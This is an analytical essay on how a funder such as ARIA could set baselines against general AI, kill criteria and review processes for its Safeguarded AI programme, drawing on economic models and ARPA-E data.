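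If AI learns to write good specifications, a programme that trains people to write them by hand will lose much of its value. Auditing specifications should remain useful for longer, because people who have to live with a grid's failures need to understand and accept the risk, whoever specified it. Accepting a risk is partly a matter of authority, so a more capable model does not remove that need, although it may help people see what they are accepting.

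### Where the comparison can go wrong

General models may have seen the answers in training, because DafnyBench takes some of its programs from public code on GitHub and most of the programs in MirrorCode are open source. If a model has memorised a solution, the baseline is too high. The programme's contribution then looks too small, at least when its own system does not benefit from the same memorisation, and a funder could stop useful work. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently memorised, so memorisation does not explain most of the results. Epoch AI also keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private. ARIA could keep private some of the test problems that its application teams wrote for Safeguarded AI, preferably at several levels of difficulty.

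Public benchmarks may also differ too much from the programme's tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, while a grid engineer works with incomplete data and colleagues who disagree. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from inside AI companies. For an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch AI met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

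Some benchmarks are poor. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks. It approved one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. A funder can use public scores as a sign that the baseline is probably moving, but can measure how far it has moved only by testing on the programme's own tasks.

Subtracting the baseline can also hide a real success. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use ARIA's open-source toolkit to train their next models. If they did, and general models got better at verification as a result, the baseline would rise, and subtracting it would treat ARIA's contribution as progress that would have happened anyway. Comparing the companies' models from before and after they adopted the toolkit would help only a little, because much else about the models would have changed too.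 A company could provide better evidence by training two small models, one with the toolkit's examples and one without, and publishing the difference.

Forecasts of the baseline are even less reliable. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, which was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR was uncertain why Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster.

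A trend can also slow down, and part of the earlier rise may have been easier than it looked. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that treats them as equal steps could be too optimistic about the next tenfold increase.

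ARIA's phrase "assuming no slowdown" covered only one possibility. Applicants could have made three forecasts of the baseline, one each for a stall, the current trend and an acceleration. In the earlier example, where the programme scores 60% after two years, its contribution is 30 percentage points if general models stall at 30%, 5 points if they reach 55%, and −15 points if they reach 75%. A funder who would pay for the work only if general models stall is relying on a stall, and could wait six months and measure the baseline again before committing the money.

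## Setting gates and kill criteria in advance

A gate saves money when it stops a project that would have failed, but it may also stop one that would have succeeded, losing everything that project would have produced. A funder can estimate before the work begins whether a gate is likely to do more good than harm.

### When a gate is worth having

Suppose a project has two phases, which cost c₁ and c₂. The finished work will be worth V if the idea behind it is sound and nothing if it is not, and the funder thinks there is a chance p that it is sound. If the funder pays for both phases whatever happens in the first, the expected value is

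pV − c₁ − c₂

A gate between the phases is a test that a sound project passes with probability s and an unsound one with probability f. The funder still pays for the first phase but pays for the second only after a pass, so the expected value becomes

−c₁ + psV − [ps + (1 − p)f]c₂

The expression in brackets is the probability of a pass. The probability of a false stop, where a sound project fails the test, is p(1 − s). The probability of a false continuation, where an unsound project passes, is (1 − p)f.

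The two projects below are hypothetical. Each costs £1m for the first phase and £18m for the second, the sums ARIA planned for machine learning. Each would be worth £300m if it succeeded.

| | Long shot, accurate gate | Better odds, weak gate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the idea is sound (p) | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that a sound project passes (s) | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that an unsound project passes (f) | 20% | 20% |
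| Value without the gate | −£4m | £11m |
| Value with the gate | About £6.9m | About £4.2m |
| Probability of a false stop | 1% | 7% |
| Probability of a false continuation | 19% | 18% |
| Chance of success after failing the test | About 1% | About 9% |

Without a gate, the long shot loses £4m on average, so it is not worth funding. The accurate gate makes it worth funding, even though five out of six projects that pass will still fail. The funder can afford these false continuations because each one costs £18m, whereas a false stop gives up £282m, the value of the work less the cost of finishing it.

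Using the weak gate as a kill criterion would make a good project worse. Sound projects fail the test 70% of the time and unsound ones 80% of the time, so failing is very weak evidence that a project is unsound. A project that fails the test still has about a 9% chance of success. That chance is worth about £27m and the second phase costs £18m, so the funder should continue. A review at that point might still help the team choose better methods.

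In general, a funder should stop after a failed test only if the chance of success is then below c₂/V, which is 6% for both projects.

Nobody knows p for provable safety, but an accurate gate makes this matter less. With the accurate gate, stopping after a failure is better than either funding both phases regardless or funding nothing, for any p between about 2% and 20%. With the weak gate, this holds only between about 5.2% and 6.8%. Reviewers who disagree about p could therefore still agree on an accurate gate, and their time is better spent improving the test than settling p.

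V needs more attention because it can change during the project. It should count only the value the project adds beyond what general AI would deliver anyway. If rapid progress in general AI cut V to £150m by the time of the review, the 6% threshold would rise to 12%, and failing even the weak test would then be enough to stop the project with better odds. A funder should therefore recalculate c₂/V shortly before each gate.

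The same reasoning explains why investors pay for experiments on ideas they would not fund outright. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a start-up that needs $11m and has a 1% chance of being worth $1bn, so investing would lose $1m on average. An experiment that reveals whether the chance is really 10% or zero is worth up to $8.9m, because nine times out of ten it saves the investor from spending the $11m. This assumes that the experiment never stops a sound project. If it stopped half of them, it would be worth only about $4m.

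Experiments are useful partly because initial judgements are poor. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite a successful venture capital firm whose partners rated each company when they first invested. Those ratings had a correlation of only 0.1 with the companies' eventual performance. This may understate the partners' skill, because it leaves out companies the firm rejected. Even so, the weak correlation is a reason to spend a first phase on an experiment rather than on fuller proposals of the kind ARIA paid for in machine learning.

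### How the threat of closure changes the work

The formula treats p as fixed, but researchers who know how they can lose their funding may choose different problems. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models someone who works for two periods and can use either a familiar method or a new one. Suppose the familiar method works 50% of the time. The new one has an estimated 42% chance of working, but a single success would raise the estimate to 70%. The best plan is to try the new method once, keep it if it works and switch to the familiar one if it fails. This plan averages slightly more than one success over the two periods, compared with exactly one for the familiar method alone.

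A worker who would lose pay or their job after an early failure will choose the familiar method. Manso finds that the cheapest contract that gets the worker to try a new method pays nothing for early success on its own and rewards later success. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for early failure. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who does the reverse. The worker also needs prompt feedback and must be able to trust the employer to keep to the contract.

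Under the model, funders should sometimes be quick to stop, because the threat of dismissal discourages idleness as well as exploration. The employer should dismiss people more readily than the prospects of the work alone would justify if the main temptation is idleness, and less readily if it is playing safe. In provable safety, playing safe is probably the bigger danger, because a team can always find a theorem that it knows how to prove. If the threat of closure pushed the team on the long shot towards such theorems and cut p from 5% to 2%, the £6.9m would disappear.

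In Manso's model, the employer sees only whether the work succeeded. A research funder can often also see which problem a team attempted, and can include that in the criterion. A team that spent a year on the agreed problem and failed would then be in a better position than one that switched to an easier problem and solved it.

Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory and found that people explored more when the pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding working biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder in the field, typically awards grants of three to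 five years for specified projects and is less forgiving at renewal.

The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of early-career prizes who still depended on grants from the NIH and elsewhere. The researchers dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, weighted the remaining prize winners to resemble the appointed scientists, and compared how each group's output changed. Appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by about 96%. The appointed scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as expected if they were taking bigger risks.

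These results cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure. Howard Hughes did not choose scientists at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. It also gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH money. The timing is more directly useful to a funder of provable safety. The two groups' output stayed close for about three years and separated only after four or five, so a review after 12 months could not have detected a benefit of this kind. The whole of Safeguarded AI lasts about three and a half years.

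About 15% of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute scientists lost their appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, nearly four in ten overall. Scientists' publication and citation records predicted the result of the second review but not the first. Those who lost their appointments received two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

Azoulay and colleagues also describe a false stop that nearly happened. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. People remember the case because he succeeded, and a funder cannot infer from it how many scientists ignored similar advice and found nothing.

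A funder who promises to tolerate failure may also choose safer projects. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) models investors who each set one policy for everything they fund. Those who promise not to stop early have to expect to pay for both phases, so they avoid projects that are worth funding only if they can stop. The long shot in the table is one such project, worth £6.9m to a funder who can stop it and −£4m to one who cannot. Competition for entrepreneurs can lead every investor in the model to promise tolerance, and then nobody funds the most radical ideas. This result is theoretical, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call for more evidence on whether tolerance changes which projects investors choose.

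Tolerating failure helps a project once it is running, but funders are more likely to back it if they are free to stop. The Howard Hughes rules suggest that a funder can keep much of both benefits by making the first review lenient and the second stricter, and by supporting anyone who fails. If the funder of the long shot promised £1m to wind down the work after a failed test, the project would still be worth about £6.1m, and its researchers would have less reason to choose low-risk problems.

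### Whether funders hold on too long

A common argument for writing kill criteria in advance is that people put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. The classic experiment is Barry Staw's from 1976. Participants played a company's finance chief. Some chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10m, while others were told that somebody else had already chosen. They all then learned how both lines had done over the next five years and divided another $20m between the two. When the chosen line was failing, people who had picked it themselves gave it much more than people who had inherited the choice.

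Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), ran the experiment with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had, and found no escalation. Participants gave more to the line that was doing better. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw had asked people to justify their first choice in writing. A Programme Director who has published a thesis has done much the same thing, so the missing step may be the one that matters most to research funders.

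FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result. A more recent preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. The effect may exist in some settings, but the evidence is too weak to assume that a particular funder will keep funding a project for too long.

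Evidence on the remedies is also thin. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* covers a 1992 comparison of ways to reduce escalation and lists a single replication, which failed. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon worked with a real organisation instead of students and found conditional support for having one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it.

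Funders can also stop too soon. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester report two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers. Managers who had wrongly continued or wrongly stopped a project expected to regret repeating the mistake. After wrongly continuing a project, some became readier to stop the next one, and after wrongly stopping a project, some became more likely to persist with a failing one. The size of these effects depended on whether a manager cared more about avoiding losses or achieving gains.

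A decision at a gate may therefore depend partly on the decider's last mistake. Funders are also more likely to find out when they wrongly continue a project than when they wrongly stop one. The continued project fails visibly, but a wrong stop usually comes to light only if somebody else succeeds with the same idea. A funder who learns only from visible mistakes will gradually become too strict.

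Written criteria reduce both problems and help even an unbiased funder. Researchers know from the start what would end their work, and reviewers cannot choose a convenient measure after seeing the results.

### The parts of a kill criterion

A complete kill criterion has five parts: an observation, a threshold, a date, an action and a decider. In the earlier example, a grid strand will close if no team has certified a controller for a 39-junction network, including switching events, by June 2027. The observation is whether a certificate exists. To prevent arguments later, the criterion should also specify which program will check the certificate and who chooses the network.

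The threshold is a 39-junction network with switching events. If the criterion had been "a realistic network", a team with a 12-junction model could have argued that it had passed. The threshold should also include the level of guarantee and the computing budget, because a certificate that takes a year to produce would be useless to a grid operator.

The date has to come while there is still money to save. If a funder spent £18m evenly over 2026 and 2027, £9m would remain at the end of 2026 but only £4.5m in June 2027. A later date gives sound projects more time to pass, which raises s, but leaves the funder less to save by stopping. A team that needs 18 months to produce any informative result should have a gate at 18 months, even though most of the money will be gone by then.

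The action in the example is to close the strand. It could also be to change the method or move the money elsewhere. It must be definite, because a promise to "review the position" commits the funder only to a meeting.

The example does not specify who decides, so nobody has to announce that the condition has been met. At ARIA the obvious candidate is the Programme Director. According to ARIA's April 2025 call for its machine-learning organisation, Programme Directors make the selection decisions, with advice from internal and outside experts, and justify them internally. A Programme Director who also decided whether a project had failed would be judging their own choice. Handing the whole decision to an outsider would lose much of what the director knows about the work. As a reasonable compromise, someone independent could establish whether the condition has been met, and the Programme Director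 could then carry out the agreed action.

### Five draft criteria

The right response to a project's failure depends on why it failed. If two good teams cannot verify a small grid, the idea may be wrong. If no good team applies, the idea may be fine and the funder may only need to wait. The drafts below show what ARIA could have written in June 2025, when it opened the competition for the £18m award. The figures in the drafts are illustrative.

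| Cause | Observation and threshold | Date | Action | Who decides whether it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Neither the machine-learning organisation nor a second team with £1m has certified a controller for a 39-junction grid with switching events, at verifier level 8 or above | 31 December 2026 | End work on controllers for physical systems and keep the work on software | Three outside experts, who also choose the grid |
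| Overtaken by general AI | On private tasks, the organisation's system scores less than 10 percentage points above the newest general agent with the same budget, at two reviews in a row | September and December 2026 | End fine-tuning and proof search, and move the money to specifications and auditing | Testers from outside the programme |
| False premise | A model with public weights completes at least half of a fixed set of expert-level cyberattack tasks | Every six months from December 2025 | Drop plans that depend on confining dangerous AI, and fund defences against it | The UK's AI Security Institute |
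| No capable team | No applicant has both certified a controller for a two-region grid with existing tools and recruited a technical lead | 1 December 2025 | Make no award, and hold the £18m for six months | Reviewers with no connection to any applicant |
| No adopter | In an application area, no organisation has signed an agreement to run a pilot and pay a fifth of its cost | 31 July 2026 | Close that area, and close the strand if no area qualifies | ARIA staff from outside the programme |

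The second team in the technical criterion would add £1m to the strand's cost, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions at stake if the programme were stopped wrongly. Even so, a year is a short time for a new organisation. If experts thought that a sound approach had only a 30% chance of passing by then, ARIA should have moved the date or treated the result as advisory.

For general AI, the criterion uses the programme's contribution instead of its raw score. It requires two poor results in a row because a new model might be released a week before a review, leaving the team no time to adopt it.

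The false-premise criterion replaces a vague sign (that a public model gives "serious help" with attacks) with a count of the tasks the model completes. Testers can apply the count consistently, but it is useful only if the tasks reflect what a real attacker needs. A model might complete half of them and still be little use to an attacker.

Under this criterion, applicants must submit a small working result as well as a proposal, to show that a capable team exists. Few would have had such a result ready by December 2025, so ARIA would have had to announce the requirement when it offered the £1m of first-phase funding. If nobody met it, ARIA could have held the money for six months to find out whether the problem was a lack of capable teams in the field or its own demand for a new UK non-profit.

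The adoption criterion requires a signed agreement rather than deployment because the software would not be finished until August or September 2027. Customers can promise staff and money before then. Public bodies such as hospitals may take longer than companies to sign, so a funder could give them a later deadline.

ARIA published parts of several of these criteria. Its closest to a complete criterion for technical failure was the "go/no-go" decision for the backend and interface teams, which lacked only a numerical threshold and a named decider. For machine learning, ARIA planned to agree technical milestones with the winning organisation during the application process, and a contract might have supplied the missing numbers. In the call, ARIA also encouraged applicants to list many research directions, expecting them to drop most of them. It did not ask what result would make them drop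 each direction, although they could have answered in a sentence for each.

On general AI, ARIA asked for a baseline and a forecast, which could serve as an observation, but attached no threshold or action to them. On the lack of a capable team, ARIA had a decision date and could fund nobody, but it set no minimum standard. On adoption, the calendar set a date for choosing two to four application areas but did not cover the case where fewer than two had a customer. The original thesis had no criterion of any kind for a false premise.

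### Gaming, slow theory and wrong thresholds

Critics of fixed criteria argue that teams will work to pass the test instead of solving the problem. If such gaming raised the chance that an unsound project passes the accurate gate from 20% to 60%, the value of the long shot under the formula would fall from £6.9m to almost nothing. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention a suggestion that entrepreneurs misrepresent their progress to secure the next round of funding, and researchers have similar incentives.

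A funder can make a test harder to game by publishing what kind of test it will be and keeping the details private. For example, the teams might know that they will face a 39-junction grid but not which one, and hand over their tools before the outside experts choose it. Preparing for the test is then much the same as doing the research. Such tests are difficult to arrange where success is a matter of opinion, as with an interface or a theory of collective decision-making, so a funder should be slower to attach a kill criterion to those projects.

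A very high pass rate is another warning sign. Manso recounts that Bank of America tested new services in 25 branches and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year, because the team was afraid that the bank would reject it if too many did. Executives then considered raising the target to 40%. ARIA tells its teams to expect a major change of course, including closure, in at least 30–50% of projects. If nearly every project passed its gates, ARIA should suspect that the gates were too easy, though it should not close sound projects to meet a quota.

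The objection that kill criteria penalise slow theoretical work is partly right. A mathematician may produce nothing for two years and then solve the problem, so a 12-month test would have a low s and resemble the weak gate in the table. Theory is also cheap. If a project needed another £300,000 and would be worth £30m if it succeeded, the funder should stop only if the chance of success had fallen below 1%, and one year without results is seldom strong enough evidence of that.

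A funder can protect theory by attaching the criterion to the more expensive work that depends on it. For example, ARIA could have written that if the new languages were not complete by September 2026, the backend programmers would build for existing formats such as Lean's. The theorists could then have continued on small grants without delaying a £14.2m software effort. For reviewing the theory itself, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's method works better than counting publications. Its scientists submit only their five best papers from the previous five years.

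Some theoretical results justify stopping work immediately, regardless of the schedule. For example, a theorem showing that safety proofs cannot be combined should end or change any work that relied on combining them.

A threshold set early can be useful even if it turns out to be somewhat wrong, as it may well be, since nobody in 2024 knew how well general AI would write proofs in 2026. If a stricter version of the accurate gate passed 60% of sound projects and 5% of unsound ones, the long shot would be worth £6.6m instead of £6.9m. If a more lenient version passed 90% of sound projects and 40% of unsound ones, the long shot would be worth about £4.9m. Either is much better than having no gate.

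The funder can also set some thresholds relative to the newest general agent, for example at 10 points above its score. Such a target rises as general AI improves, whereas a fixed target of 60% becomes easier to meet. For other thresholds, the funder can allow changes until a fixed time before the gate, perhaps three months, and require a written reason. The recalibration that Ammann favours is then compatible with a kill criterion, because nobody can move the threshold after seeing the result.

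No list of criteria will cover everything that might go wrong, so a funder has to keep the power to stop a project for unforeseen reasons. Using that power often would undermine the trust that, in Manso's model, makes people willing to try a new method. The funder can limit the damage by paying for a proper wind-down whenever it stops a project that has met its written conditions.

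## Running reviews and taking the decision

A written condition for stopping work is useful only if somebody checks it in time and has the power to act. At ARIA, funded teams report every quarter, and the Programme Director can change or end their projects. Annual evaluations of whole programmes began only in 2025–26.

### What teams report and who checks it

Before a project starts, the team and the programme staff agree on its milestones. Projects within a programme also need a delivery plan that lists the main risks. Under ARIA's guidance for applicants, the team then reports each quarter. It marks every milestone as on track, delayed, completed or changed, adds evidence where necessary, and describes what it has learned and what is holding it up. ARIA expects the report to take two to four hours and the review meeting about one hour. Smaller projects report in less detail.

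The programme staff reply in writing and rate the project green, amber or red. ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, uses almost the same colours but defines them differently, according to the National Academies' review of its first six years, *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

| Colour | Meaning at ARIA | Meaning at ARPA-E | Share of ARPA-E's quarterly ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Exceptional progress and high confidence | On track and meeting milestones | 55% |
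| Amber (yellow at ARPA-E) | Credible progress, with known uncertainties and plans for dealing with them | Missed milestones but can recover | 38% |
| Red | Serious problems that need substantial changes | Missed go/no-go milestones and may not recover | 7% |

A team making steady progress would be rated green at ARPA-E but could be rated amber at ARIA. ARIA tells teams that many projects will spend much of their time in amber and that the rating is not a criticism. This gives researchers less reason to hide problems, but a rating shared by so many projects does not help anyone decide which ones to stop. A grid team that needs one more lemma to complete a certificate could be amber, and so could a team that has found no way to handle switching events, provided each had a plan. Whoever decides at a gate therefore has to look at the evidence for each milestone.

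Feedback can also come late. ARIA answers nearly all quarterly reports within 30 working days, or six weeks, so a team could be almost halfway through the next quarter before learning it was in trouble.

Quarterly reports compare a project with its own milestones, so they cannot show that a whole strand has lost its purpose. Every team working on proof search could be meeting its milestones in the quarter when a general model overtook them all. The annual programme evaluation is better suited to detecting this. ARIA introduced it to inform decisions about future investment. It also introduced project benchmarking, which is meant to help staff monitor progress and speed, and correct problems. In the same year, ARIA added "Portfolio management too passive" to its main strategic risks. Its response includes annual reviews of whether each programme is still relevant and focused on the most pressing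 questions.

A year is a long gap between such reviews when general models improve as fast as METR's measurements suggest. A programme like Safeguarded AI should repeat its comparison with general models at least every six months, even if the rest of the review stays annual.

### What the contract allows

ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) is a template for universities and other recipients that are not selling goods or services. Companies sign different agreements. After each quarterly review, and after considering the recipient's views, ARIA can do any of five things:

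- let the work continue as planned
- raise or lower the grant
- redefine the agreed outputs
- require the team to take steps to improve
- end the agreement.

Both sides must sign a written variation to change the work or the grant, but the recipient may not unreasonably refuse one.

ARIA can end a grant for poor performance if the team has carried out an agreed improvement plan and still not improved. If the problem can be fixed, ARIA must first explain how to fix it and allow a reasonable time to do so. Either side can also end the agreement at any time with 60 days' notice, without giving a reason.

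ARIA can therefore legally stop a project without a kill criterion. The criterion matters more to the researchers, because without one they have a contract that ARIA can end for any reason at two months' notice. If they can't tell what would lead ARIA to end it, they may choose safer problems, as people do in Manso's model when they fear dismissal.

The notice period also affects when to schedule a gate. Suppose a team spends £100,000 a month and misses a decisive milestone at the end of March. If ARIA gives notice at once, the team will spend about £200,000 more before the grant ends. If ARIA first allows a quarter for improvement and gives notice at the end of June, the team will spend about £500,000. The extra £300,000 may be worth paying if the team has a good chance of recovering, but the funder should include it in the cost of the gate.

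When ARIA ends a grant by giving notice, the recipient returns any unspent money within 30 days, and ARIA pays the unavoidable costs of cancelling subcontracts. ARIA can demand the whole grant back only in cases such as bribery, fraud or an unlawful subsidy, so a university does not have to repay it all because of an honest failure. ARIA will cover the normal statutory or contractual costs of ending someone's employment only if the university hired that person for the project and the grant letter names them.

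PhD students have better protection. If ARIA has agreed to fund a student for the whole PhD, it keeps paying after the project ends, and the student and supervisor adjust the research. ARIA could make a similar promise to postdoctoral researchers. If each cost £80,000 a year, supporting two of them for six months would cost £80,000. That is far less generous than the two years of support the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave scientists who lost their appointments, but it would make it easier for people to leave their jobs for a project that is likely to close.

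### Why a funder needs to be free to underspend

A funder that has to use up its budget has little reason to stop anything. Suppose a project would cost £5m to finish and would be worth £100m if it succeeded, but has only a 3% chance of success. Continuing would lose £2m on average, so the funder should stop. But if the funder would forfeit the unspent £5m at the end of the financial year, stopping saves it nothing. In the terms used earlier, its own c₂ falls to zero, and so does the chance of success below which it would stop.

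ARIA works within annual limits that Parliament approves. In 2025–26 it spent £152.3m against a limit of £183.9m, and it says it does not try to maximise spending. It adjusts funding during the year as evidence arrives, and may scale, adapt or stop programmes as a result. In January 2026 it forecast spending of about £150m, give or take £15m, and it did not then rush to spend the rest of its limit before the end of March.

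ARIA's research spending rose from £16.5m to £128.5m in a single year, and late contracts or slow hiring could account for much of the gap of almost £32m, so the gap does not measure how much work ARIA stopped. A figure for the money it released by closing or shrinking projects would be better evidence. A public body can also use this freedom only within limits. ARIA treats budgeting as a medium risk because underspending or overspending can affect funding elsewhere in its department and the Treasury.

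Donald Trump tried to cut ARPA-E's budget to zero in 2017. The agency sets aside the full cost of each project at the start, often for three years, in case it has no budget the next year. This protects teams from politics, but managers can still end a failing project.

### What ARPA-E's records show

Steven Chu, who set up ARPA-E, told Grove that the agency kept projects on "a very short leash". Programme managers had to understand the work well enough to discuss it with the teams every quarter, and Chu said researchers often welcomed these conversations because the managers helped them solve technical problems. The agency also required the managers to be completely honest about what was and was not working. If a project failed, ARPA-E withdrew the money but did not hold the failure against the researchers when they next applied.

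That last rule costs a funder almost nothing and removes one reason for researchers to avoid difficult problems. ARIA similarly tells applicants for its small seed grants that learning an approach will not work is "an excellent result" if the idea and the method were good. Chu also argued that a team with nothing to show after three months has a problem. That may be true of the battery experiments in Chu's own laboratory, but it would be a poor rule for the slower theoretical work in Safeguarded AI. A quarterly conversation can still help a mathematician if the funder doesn't treat it as a test.

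The agency's internal data are better evidence than Chu's recollections. ARPA-E gave Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, consultants to the National Academies' committee, anonymised records of applications, reviewers' scores, quarterly ratings, milestones and results. Managers added or deleted a milestone in at least 45% of projects. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the database did not separately record edits to existing milestones. The average award was $2.3m. On average, budgets grew by $0.2m and projects ran half a year longer than planned.

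Early terminations were much rarer. The National Academies count 25 among 440 completed projects, or about 6%, but elsewhere give the number of completed projects as 234, which would make the rate about 11%. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red when they ended.

The quarterly ratings show why ARPA-E did not close projects automatically. A red project had a 66% chance of being red again the next quarter, a 29% chance of turning yellow and a 5% chance of turning green. If 100 projects turned red, a rule that closed any project after two consecutive red quarters would close 66 of them. If the same odds applied again, about 22 of those would otherwise have improved by the following quarter. This estimate is probably too high, because projects that ARPA-E closed received no further ratings. But some projects recovered after several red quarters and ran to the end.

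A project's colour could also improve without any improvement in the research. ARPA-E's managers could drop or postpone milestones as well as award the colours, so a project could turn green because its target had become easier. Goldstein and Kearney found that milestone changes and ratings were correlated, but the records did not include the reason for each change. A funder that wants to learn from its reviews should record the reason every time and keep the original milestone beside the new one.

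In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied how managers used their power to abandon, shrink or expand projects. Managers often changed projects, especially their length, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects whose length or budget they had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than others that ended up at a similar size. For example, a project cut from $3m to $2m tended to produce less than another that also finished at $2m.

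The study concludes that active management can make public research funding more productive if the funder also takes large risks at the start. The results fit that view, since managers seem to have taken money from weaker projects. But those projects may instead have produced less because their funding was cut, and people left or stopped writing up their work. Nobody kept funding the terminated projects to see whether they would have succeeded, so the study cannot give the rate of false stops. It also measures early results such as papers and patents, which may have little to do with whether a technology eventually changes an industry.

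Even simple counts of results can be disputed. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that a study of the agency's start-ups had left out companies that grew from university research.

The history of DARPA, the defence agency that ARPA-E copied, doesn't clearly show whether strict gates help. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that DARPA relied on choosing good people in the 1960s and 1990s, and put more weight on go/no-go reviews in 1975–77 and 2001–08. Its most famous project, the computer network Arpanet, dates from the 1960s. One success is weak evidence for the looser approach, but it shows that a funder can get a major result without strict gates.

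The paper also addresses the earlier finding that biologists did better when the Howard Hughes Medical Institute let them choose their own direction. It argues that researchers at agencies like DARPA lose some freedom but programme managers gain it, so much of the exploration happens when managers design programmes and choose projects. This is plausible, but it depends on having very good managers. The evidence is also less independent than the number of publications suggests, because all four authors took part in the National Academies' review, two as committee members and the other two, Goldstein and Kearney, in other roles.

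A funder could run a small experiment to estimate how often it closes projects by mistake. Suppose ARIA decided to close 20 projects over two years. It could choose five of them at random and give each another six months and £100,000. If a fifth of the closures were mistakes that six months would reveal, ARIA would have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one. The experiment would cost £500,000 and provide evidence about mistaken closures that funders otherwise almost never get.

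### When the author of a programme also judges it

The defence analyst Richard Van Atta described a DARPA programme manager as someone who "conceives and owns the program". ARIA's Programme Directors have much the same role, and they also judge the progress of the teams they chose. ARIA bars its staff and their families from applying for its grants, which deals with financial conflicts of interest but not with the more common problem that people want their own ideas to succeed.

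The conflict is mild when a Programme Director reviews one project among many. If ARIA closed one of its 22 theory projects, the Programme Director could spend the money on a better one, and the programme might look stronger. The conflict is much more serious when the evidence counts against a whole strand or the thesis behind it, because closing the strand means publicly admitting a mistake. The conflict might also lead a Programme Director to stop good work too soon. If a theory team were close to proving that safety proofs cannot be combined for realistic systems, its result would be very valuable to ARIA but unwelcome to anyone whose programme depended on combining them.

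Fixed terms help a little. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* argues that ARPA-E's fixed terms remove internal competition for promotion and attract people willing to take risks. But people who will soon need another job also have a reason to want a success on their record.

ARPA-E's data offer an indirect test of the size of the bias. Its programme directors normally serve for three years, and 70% of projects had at least one change of director. If directors protected projects they had chosen, their successors should have closed more of them. The National Academies found no relationship between a change of director and either early termination or a final rating of red or green. This is mildly reassuring, but there were only 25 terminations, and a project that closes early has less time to change director, so the analysis could have missed an effect. The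 result is also weak evidence about whole programmes, where the conflict is strongest.

ARPA-E relies partly on argument between colleagues. Its programme directors must all be in the office during the same two weeks each month, and they criticise one another's plans under a rule of "constructive confrontation" borrowed from Intel. Several former directors told the committee that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. The committee heard praise for this practice in interviews but had no comparison with an agency that doesn't use it.

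A funder can combine this with other remedies, which suit different decisions:

| Remedy | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Establishing whether a team has met a stated condition | They may undervalue new ideas, or want grants from the programme themselves |
| Red team | Finding faults in working software and its specification | It needs something to attack, so it is little use for early theory |
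| Separate reviewer | Deciding whether to close a strand or a programme | The reviewer knows less about the work |
| Published criteria | Preventing anyone from changing the test after seeing the result | They cannot cover every event |
| Challenge from colleagues | Exposing weak arguments before the agency commits money | Colleagues may go easy on people who will later review them |

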